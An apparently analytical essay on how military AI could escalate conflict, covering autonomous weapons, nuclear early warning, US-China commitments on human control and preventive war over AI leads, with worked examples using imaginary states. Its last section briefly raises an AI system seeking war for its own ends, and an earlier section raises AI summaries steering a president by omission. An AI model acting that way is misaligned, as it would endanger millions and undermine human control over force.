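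In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the US commands for the Pacific and Europe among the network's partners, and states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But if options arrive in seconds, human approval becomes the slowest step, and a commander under attack will want to shorten it.

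Reliability is another concern. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. The Pentagon also has less time for testing, because its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry object that this is too little time to learn how a model fails.

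### How a flash war would unfold

In a flash war, human approval would come too late. Suppose Arvia and Belmar, the imaginary states from the cyber example, station armed robot boats on either side of a sea boundary, and each boat returns fire automatically. A sensor on an Arvian boat misidentifies a flock of birds as a missile, and the boat fires 100 shots. Belmar's boats detect the shots and fire back, and then Arvia's boats return fire.

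The first detection was false, but every later alarm is correct because each side really is under attack. An officer who opens the log a minute later will find one false alarm near the top of a long list of real attacks, and may not be able to tell which alarm was false.

The exchange fades or grows depending on how strongly each side replies. Arvia's boats fire 0.8 shots for every shot they receive. Belmar's boats fire one in the calm setting and 1.5 in the aggressive setting.

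| Round | Calm: Belmar fires | Calm: Arvia replies | Aggressive: Belmar fires | Aggressive: Arvia replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 150 | 120 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 | 180 | 144 |
| 3 | 64 | 51 | 216 | 173 |
| 10 | 13 | 11 | 774 | 619 |

The product of the two ratios determines whether the exchange grows or shrinks. In the calm setting it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so each round is a fifth smaller than the one before. In the aggressive setting it is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so each round is a fifth larger. If every reply takes three seconds, ten rounds of two replies each take one minute.

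Arvia's boats follow the same rule in both cases, and they always return less fire than they receive. Arvia's engineers could test the boats thoroughly and conclude that they tend to calm an exchange, yet the boats could still end up in a spiral because of a number in Belmar's software. The engineers would be unlikely to know that number, because armed forces keep such numbers secret.

Real boats run out of ammunition and sink, which would limit the exchange. So a faulty sensor would more plausibly cause a flash battle than a flash war. The battle would become a war only if leaders chose to fight on or the two states had given their software authority over much larger forces. Leaders would be deciding whether to fight on just after a battle in which each side's records indicate that the other was at fault.

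*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, describes a wargame in which experts played out a crisis in East Asia, with both sides relying heavily on autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that players can escalate in this way but not how likely they are to do so.

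### The 2010 stock market crash

The usual comparison is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell more than 9 per cent during the day, much of it in about five minutes. The temporary loss was about $1 trillion. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer, a mathematician and a former bond trader, uses the crash as a warning for armed forces.

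The article calls high-frequency trading programs the primary drivers of the crash, but the official investigation by two American market regulators gave a more complicated account. Markets were already nervous that afternoon when an investment firm used an automated program to sell about $4 billion of futures contracts (agreements to trade at a set price on a later date). The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

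Several features of the market failure carry over to weapons. Each program followed a rule that made sense by itself, but together they caused the damage. Nobody could see the whole system while it was failing. Human intervention did not necessarily help, because some investors saw prices fall and sold too. Officers who step into a fast exchange of fire might likewise add to it.

The differences are at least as important. Prices recovered most of the loss within the hour, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but no one can cancel a missile strike. On the other hand, trading programs can move billions of dollars without moving anything physical, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and missiles take minutes to arrive. Traders were also free to let computers buy and sell, while armed forces can choose to give their weapons much less authority. The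 crash shows that fast automated systems can interact badly, but not how often armed forces would connect weapons in a way that allows this.

### Circuit breakers between enemies

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops trading when prices move too fast. The New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, and regulators extended them to individual shares after 2010. A similar mechanism helped during the flash crash. At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

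An exchange can do this because it controls all the trading on its own system. Two enemies have no such authority above them. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article acknowledges this problem and proposes a treaty in which states would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the types of weapon in use. If the measure rose too fast, every autonomous weapon and decision-support system on both sides would pause or scale back its attacks. Sensors would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

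The article concedes that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying just below the threshold for a pause. A side that pauses while its enemy continues could lose ships in seconds, so each has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to. An attacker might also trigger the pause on purpose and strike while the defender's weapons were idle. The article cites the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors can count shells and take samples from factories, but an army could change its software an hour after inspectors left.

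One state can act alone to limit escalation. If Arvia cuts its ratio from 0.8 to 0.6, the product in the aggressive setting falls to 0.9 and the exchange dies out, even if Belmar changes nothing. Arvia would, however, absorb more fire than it returns. It could also limit how many shots its boats may fire before an officer has to approve more. Neither measure requires a treaty or inspections, but Arvia would have to guess how strongly Belmar's boats respond, and commanders may refuse to accept the losses.

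### The Patriot shootdowns

Military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", whose command a weapon needs before it uses force, from a human "on the loop", who oversees the weapon's operation (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). Both arrangements can fail, as the best-documented mistaken attacks by automated weapons show. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

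On 23 March, a Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They relied on the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the crew's training had not prepared them well for false alarms.

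On 2 April, Patriot radars tracked what appeared to be a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomy policy, describes how an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit an American Navy jet and killed its pilot.

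In a later review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned to trust the system's software. It also noted that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. With so many friendly aircraft and so few real threats, even a low rate of false alarms was dangerous.

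Neither error escalated the war, because the victims were allies who knew that the Americans had not meant to kill them. If a battery made the same mistake with a Chinese or Russian aircraft during a standoff, that would be accidental escalation, and the other government would have less reason to believe it was an accident. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published questions to the defence secretary about friendly fire by autonomous systems, and about whether adversaries might deliberately cause incidents to damage American alliances.

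### Autonomy in current drone warfare

Most drones in the war in Ukraine still need a person to choose the target, but software increasingly completes the attack. A pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that this guidance could raise the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

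Jamming gives armies a reason to build drones that need no network access. Cutting off a connection usually makes an AI system less able to act, but a drone that carries its own sensors, software and explosive can still kill someone, and an officer can no longer call it back.

Fully autonomous attacks on people are harder to confirm. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. They did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told the military news site Task & Purpose that American adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. He did not say how close those weapons are to use.

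The United States is also expanding its use of autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and its planners received near-term deadlines two months later, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon by the operator's role rather than the hardware, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, so an old air-defence gun can qualify as well as a new drone.

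Contrary to a common belief, the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out these main requirements:

- Designers must build each weapon so that the people in charge of it can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force.
- The armed forces must test weapons realistically, including against enemies who adapt.
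- A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must stop or ask its operator for further input.
- Operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior approval. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by targeting objects such as missiles. A battery like the Patriots of 2003 would probably qualify, although that kind of weapon has the clearest record of fatal mistakes. The exemption exists because nobody can approve each shot against a salvo that arrives within seconds. The directive also excludes cyber weapons, so it does not apply to the agents that Army Cyber Command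 wants.

When the Pentagon published the 2023 text, Michael Horowitz, then in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Its effect so depends on how strictly officials apply it. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waivers, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The 2023 requirements still applied in July.

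Lawmakers have also proposed rules. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive would then cover software like Maven. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that more detailed Senate proposals face an uncertain path through Congress.

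Another proposal comes from three House members of both parties. The Office of Rep. Beyer's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so a person who merely supervised a weapon might be enough. That is looser than the description in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), which presents the bill as ensuring that humans make the final decision on lethal force. The bill's stronger provision would make commanders check AI-generated targets against a non-AI source for five years. This would address the danger of approving a machine's mistake, but the checks would take time, and an army striking 1,000 targets a day would need more reviewers or fewer strikes.

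### The case that autonomy reduces the danger

People make fatal mistakes without automation. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards them. Software that challenged the crew's report might have saved the airliner. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, similarly argues in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* that people and machines should catch each other's errors, with software processing data quickly and a person supplying context and legal judgement.

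Having a person review a machine's recommendation can work if the person's check is independent of the machine's. If the person also relies on the machine for the evidence, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado, there is only one check.

Robotic weapons can also hold their fire until a threat is certain, because their owners would lose only equipment. A pilot who suspects an attack, by contrast, has seconds to protect his own life. Armed forces would have to program uncrewed aircraft to wait, and they may be reluctant to do so with expensive machines.

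The strongest evidence on this side concerns how governments react to losing a drone. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump prepared air strikes but called them off, saying that the expected 150 deaths were not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports the same pattern among wargame players, who responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft.

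But a government that cares less about losing drones than crews may send more of them into dangerous places. If a lost drone were only a tenth as likely as a lost crew to start a serious clash, but the government lost 20 times as many drones as it would have lost crews, the risk would double. The restraint also depends on only a machine being lost. If an autonomous weapon killed a foreign crew by mistake, the crew's government would have to respond to the same deaths as if an officer had fired.

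## Nuclear warning, command and retaliatory forces

Leaders have the least time to decide against escalating when a warning system reports incoming nuclear missiles. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach Washington, and one fired from a submarine off the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes. AI in the warning system could distort their decision by misreading data or shaping the information they receive. AI used elsewhere could add pressure by helping an adversary find the missiles and submarines a state relies on for retaliation.

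### From sensor to president

The American system, which runs on closed networks, has five main steps.

| Step | What happens | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites sense a rocket's heat within about a minute, and radars pick up the missile several minutes later | Software has sorted these signals for decades, and newer AI could do more of the work |
| Assessment | Warning officers judge whether the attack is real | Planned as an aid |
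| Conference | Commanders brief the president and set out the options | Planned as an aid |
| Decision | The president alone decides | Policy rules it out |
| Launch | Crews check a coded order and fire | Policy requires human action |

Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of nuclear attack. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve commanders' decision-making but must never make the decision for them.

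*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes JADC2, the Pentagon's strategy for connecting the sensors and commanders of all its services. The strategy relies on AI to take in, organise and analyse information, and one of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control. This could give a president more complete information, but it could also increase the entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces.

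The United States and Russia keep some missiles ready to launch within minutes, before an enemy's warheads land. Other states would have more time to catch a mistake. France does not keep missiles ready to launch in this way, and according to SIPRI, China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. The American, Russian and French leaders can each order a nuclear strike alone, whereas China may require a group to agree. A false alarm is therefore most dangerous in the United States and Russia, where one person may have to judge it in minutes.

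### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers then checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes.

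On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Its sensors had actually detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

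SIPRI reasonably treats Petrov's decision as evidence that human judgement matters during a nuclear alarm. But Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm even if he had reported it as real.

An automated analyst would have been useful in 1979 only if it had independent data. The exercise was designed to look like an attack, so a program that read only the headquarters' feed would probably have confirmed an attack. A program with direct access to the satellites and radars could have detected within seconds that their data contradicted the feed, faster than officers could by telephone.

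The Soviet early-warning system already analysed its data automatically in 1983. Its computer gave a false alarm the highest reliability rating, and Petrov, the duty officer, was right to overrule it. A modern image classifier might do better if its developers had trained it on sunlit clouds, which caused the alarm, but the system was new and its designers had not foreseen this fault. Petrov's best argument also didn't depend on sensor data. He reasoned that a government starting a nuclear war would launch many more than five missiles, the number the system had reported. Someone could write that argument into software as a rule, but an enemy who learned of the rule could launch only five missiles at first so that the software would dismiss the attack as a false alarm.

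### Misreading a crisis

There has never been a nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train warning systems on tests, simulations and years of data from ordinary days. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to making AI safe for nuclear decisions.

False alarms are more dangerous in a crisis because officers have more reason to believe them. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real, and officers would be right to doubt it. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might rise to one in 100, and the same alarm would then have about a 91 per cent chance of being real.

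But a crisis also brings jamming, the dispersal of forces and conventional missile launches, which the system has rarely encountered. If these raise its false-alarm rate to one day in 20, the chance that an alarm is real falls to about 17 per cent. An officer who still relied on the peacetime rate would put that chance at 91 per cent. The system might also keep showing a precise confidence score calculated from data that no longer applied.

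Independent sensors are the best protection against error, because satellites and radars will seldom be wrong at the same time if their errors are unrelated. Software that merges their data into one assessment can weaken this protection unless officers can also see each sensor's data separately.

### Tilting a leader's judgement

AI could also contribute to nuclear war even when every sensor is working. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber and nuclear security, argue that current systems could do so by amplifying human cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

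One of these blind spots is psychic numbing, the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. In a 1997 experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people valued saving 4,500 lives in a refugee camp of 11,000 more than saving the same number in a camp of 250,000. A decision-support system could worsen this numbing without making any factual error, for example by showing two million estimated deaths as one figure in a table that compares three strike options by missiles destroyed, cost and deaths.

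Information overload is a more practical problem. At normal speaking speed, an adviser can say about 900 words in six minutes. AI can produce thousands of pages in that time, so a person or program has to choose which 900 words the president hears. A good summary would reduce the overload, but the program that wrote it would have more influence over what the president hears. If the summary did not mention that radar had not confirmed the launches, the president might not know to ask about it.

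This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on leaders using a real AI system in a nuclear crisis. The wargame experiments support it only partially, because the models' advice varied greatly with the design of the test. People can also favour nuclear use without advice from AI. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, about 59 per cent of Americans said they would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it ended a war that might otherwise kill 20,000 American soldiers. A model that plainly described what would probably happen to the victims might restrain such people.

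AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war soon. This prediction conflicts with Slovic and Lin's account less than the titles suggest, because in their account a person could still give the launch order.

SIPRI argues that AI can tell leaders less about mysteries, such as whether a rival government intends to attack, than about puzzles, such as where a missile will land. Physics determines where a missile lands, so a computer can predict it well. A rival's intentions are much harder to infer from data, partly because the rival may be bluffing or undecided.

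American plans to stop missiles before launch depend partly on predicting intentions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is increasingly using AI in systems meant to predict a nuclear launch and identify what it could disable to prevent one. Officers call such action "left of launch", or earlier on a timeline, and it can include cyberattacks, sabotage and air or missile strikes. Acting on a correct prediction could save a city, but if a rival is only moving its launchers to protect them, attacking them could start a nuclear war.

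### Finding hidden forces

AI used outside the nuclear system may be the larger danger. States hide nuclear missiles on lorries and in submarines so that enough would survive a first strike to retaliate. Machine learning can help find launchers in satellite images and detect faint submarine engine sounds in ocean noise. Combined with accurate conventional missiles or nuclear ones, these techniques could threaten a state's retaliatory forces.

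Suppose Belmar, one of the two imaginary rivals from the earlier examples, has 50 lorries, each carrying one nuclear missile with a single warhead. Arvia destroys 80 per cent of the lorries it locates, and its missile defences can stop ten warheads. If Arvia locates 90 per cent of the lorries, then on average 50 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 14 warheads survive, and four of those would get past the defences.

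| Lorries Arvia can locate | Warheads left after Arvia strikes first | Warheads that then get through | Warheads that get through if Belmar fires first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46 | 36 | 40 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 14 | 4 | 40 |

If Arvia's detection is poor, Belmar loses little by waiting, because it can land 40 warheads if it launches before an attack and 36 if it launches after one. If Arvia's detection is good, Belmar could lose nine-tenths of its ability to retaliate by waiting. Belmar would face this risk even though Arvia has built no extra missiles and may have bought the new satellites and software just to find Belmar's tanks.

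Firing first would still start a nuclear war, so Belmar's leaders would have little reason to do it outside a crisis. They might do it if they already thought an attack was likely, for example after a false alarm or after finding an intruder in the computers that schedule their launchers' repairs. They also don't know how much Arvia can detect. Arvia could try to reassure them by revealing how well its detection works, but Belmar would then learn how to defeat it.

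Belmar has less drastic options than firing. It could build more missiles, scatter them sooner in a crisis, adopt launch on warning, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. These steps would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed, but the last two would also make an accidental launch more likely. According to SIPRI, concern about increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

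### Why a disarming strike remains hard

Even in the table's worst case, Arvia would be taking an enormous risk. Each lorry has a 28 per cent chance of surviving. If those chances are independent, the chance that Arvia destroys all 50 is 0.72⁵⁰, or less than one in ten million. Missile defences that always stopped ten warheads would raise Arvia's chance of escaping retaliation to about 13 per cent, leaving an 87 per cent chance that at least one nuclear warhead would hit it.

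Locating a lorry once also isn't enough, because it can move. After half an hour at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within a 20-kilometre radius, an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. Arvia would have to keep tracking it and send the missile new directions in flight. Lorries usually keep to roads, which narrows the search, but tunnels and bad weather can hide them.

Submarines are even harder to find and follow. The World Economic Forum's *Resilience, Peace and Security* (2018) notes that the United States had experimented with autonomous boats able to track an enemy submarine for thousands of miles. But a boat must first find the submarine, and better software cannot detect a sound that never reached the sensor. The submarine's crew would probably notice a vessel following them and could try to evade it. The defender might also use AI to design decoys or choose less predictable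 patrol routes.

SIPRI expects key parts of the second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. It is more worried about India, North Korea and Pakistan, whose forces are smaller and less varied. Size matters because, at the same 90 per cent detection rate, a state with 1,000 warheads on separate launchers would have about 280 left, far more than Arvia's defences could stop.

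The assumption that each lorry is found or missed independently may be too reassuring, though. If all of Belmar's lorries share a feature that Arvia's software has learned to recognise, Arvia may find nearly all of them, but it may find almost none if Belmar then changes its camouflage. A leader might be told that the system finds 90 per cent of lorries on average without learning that it tends to find or miss them all together.

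Attacks on nuclear-capable forces have not always led to nuclear use. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. In 2024 Russia broadened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons and specifically mentioned drones, but it did not respond to the attacks with nuclear weapons. This is useful evidence of restraint, but weaker evidence of how a state would respond to a disarming attack, because Russia kept its missile submarines and most of its land-based missiles, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

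SIPRI argues that researchers have given too little attention to AI outside nuclear systems, though it does not rank the escalation risk from such AI above the risk from AI inside them. There is a good case for doing so. Governments have a strong interest in keeping launch decisions under human control, and several have promised to do this. But they have an equally strong interest in better surveillance, and a satellite network bought for conventional war can threaten a rival's nuclear forces even if nobody intended it to.

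### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower than Chatham House's description of it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, because a president who orders a strike after reading an AI system's recommendation has still formally controlled the decision. Chatham House proposes extending the commitment to every nuclear-armed state, with separate declarations by leaders if a joint one proves too difficult.

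The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022 by promising human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and advice, though having an officer check an AI-written assessment would presumably count as human involvement.

In the US defence act for 2025, Congress declared it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The provision does not make violations a crime. A stricter 2023 bill would have barred federal funding for using autonomous systems without meaningful human control to launch nuclear weapons, but it did not pass.

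According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep human control over nuclear use. Russia joined neither the 2022 promise nor the Lima statement. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis, sensors would monitor for nuclear explosions and lost communications, and a few officers in a bunker would then decide whether to launch. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed, so the person who ordered its launch might be unable to recall it.

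### The US–China talks of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in September 2026. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US kept chip export controls out of the proposal. During Xi's state visit later that week, he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's official account, cited in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026).

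The visit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council referred to "AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

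The channel could help with some accidents caused by AI. If a Chinese AI agent accidentally entered an American military network, Beijing could warn Washington before investigators drew their own conclusions. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still included no details on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

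A hotline also helps only if someone answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an AI emergency. At the summit, the governments also made a less publicised promise to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). That work may therefore matter as much for nuclear risk as the new channel.

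The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, one general's approval of an entire air campaign could be enough, whereas the first would also require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

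### What the promises leave open

| Promise | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision | How much of a warning or briefing AI may write |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Warning, advice and the time allowed to decide |
| US defence act for 2025 | Human action to carry out a president's order | Whatever happens before the order |
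| United States and China, November 2026, as Bessent described it | Launching a "major" military operation | What counts as major, and what the human must do |

These promises address the scenario in which a computer launches nuclear missiles on its own. They are useful because a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might otherwise be tempted to automate retaliation. Governments also give up little by making them, since leaders rarely want to hand over their most important power.

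The promises would be hard to verify. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no comparable physical test exists for AI. An inspector might confirm that a launch console has two keys, but could not easily learn whether a model had misread the warning given to the officers turning them. Even the older kind of inspection has declined, since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

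None of the four promises restricts the use of AI to search for another state's launchers and submarines. A ban would be difficult to write, because the same satellites and software also track tanks, storms and fishing boats. States could instead agree not to follow one another's missile submarines in certain waters, or not to attack nuclear command systems in a conventional war. Those limits would apply to what armed forces do with the information, regardless of which software found it.

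## Deliberate escalation: striking a rival's AI, and an AI that seeks war

A government might deliberately start a war because it fears a rival's lead in AI or is confident in its own, whereas most of the pathways so far begin with an error, such as a false report, a stray intrusion or a misread sensor. Some researchers also worry about an AI system trying to cause a war for its own ends. There is plenty of historical evidence about governments attacking rivals to stop them growing stronger, but the concern about a war-seeking AI system rests on reasoning and a few exercises.

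### Fighting now or later

A state starts a preventive war because fighting now looks better than fighting later. Leaders could have this motive if they expected a rival to become far more powerful by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider the extreme case of a "decisive strategic advantage", which would let one state get its way in every sphere indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be technically impossible, but a rival that believed it was possible might still attack.

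Suppose Arvia and Belmar, the imaginary rivals from earlier examples, compete over a stake worth 100 points, and each now holds half. Belmar is behind in AI and has three choices:

- It can wait. It keeps its 50 points unless Arvia gains a decisive lead and uses it, in which case Belmar loses everything.
- It can sabotage Arvia's AI project. This halves the danger and costs Belmar 5 points, including the risk of retaliation.
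- It can go to war. It has an even chance of winning the whole stake and the fighting costs it 20 points, so war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30.

| Chance that Arvia gains a decisive lead and uses it | Value of waiting | Value of sabotage | Value of war now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 42.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 | 30 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 30 |

With these numbers, Belmar's best choice is to wait if the danger is below 20 per cent, use sabotage if it is between 20 and 60 per cent, and fight if it is higher.

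Even in the bottom row, a deal could leave both states better off than a war. Arvia could promise Belmar 40 points permanently, which is more than Belmar expects from fighting, and keep 60 for itself. But once Arvia had its lead, it could take the 40 points back, and Belmar knows this. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides understand the situation perfectly.

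Patell and Guest point out that a rival of the United States might doubt three things: that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The danger depends on all three being true, so their probabilities multiply. If Belmar thought each was 90 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the danger would be 73 per cent and war would look best, but at 50 per cent each, the danger would be about 12 per cent and Belmar would wait. Partial reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent an attack.

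Nuclear weapons change this calculation by making war more damaging. If Belmar lost 60 points by fighting instead of 20, war would be worth −10 and waiting would always be better. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. An attacker would have difficulty finding every hidden weapon and could not realistically test a disarming first strike beforehand. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, reaching AGI first would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival would have much less reason to attack in advance.

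Leaders may not see it that way. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than how close it really is. His example is Japan, which in 1941 launched a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. But Mueller also thinks that China's leaders might have no interest in attacking American AI projects, and might be content to let the Americans get there first and then put the technology to better use.

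*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and judges the probability of war low in absolute terms. It finds that a preventive war is relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to stop a rival getting it. Although the leader has less to fear, it may expect its monopoly to end and its new technology to let it use force with few losses. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, Burdette and Demelash write that preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power and considers force "a cost-effective solution".

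### The proposal to deter by sabotage

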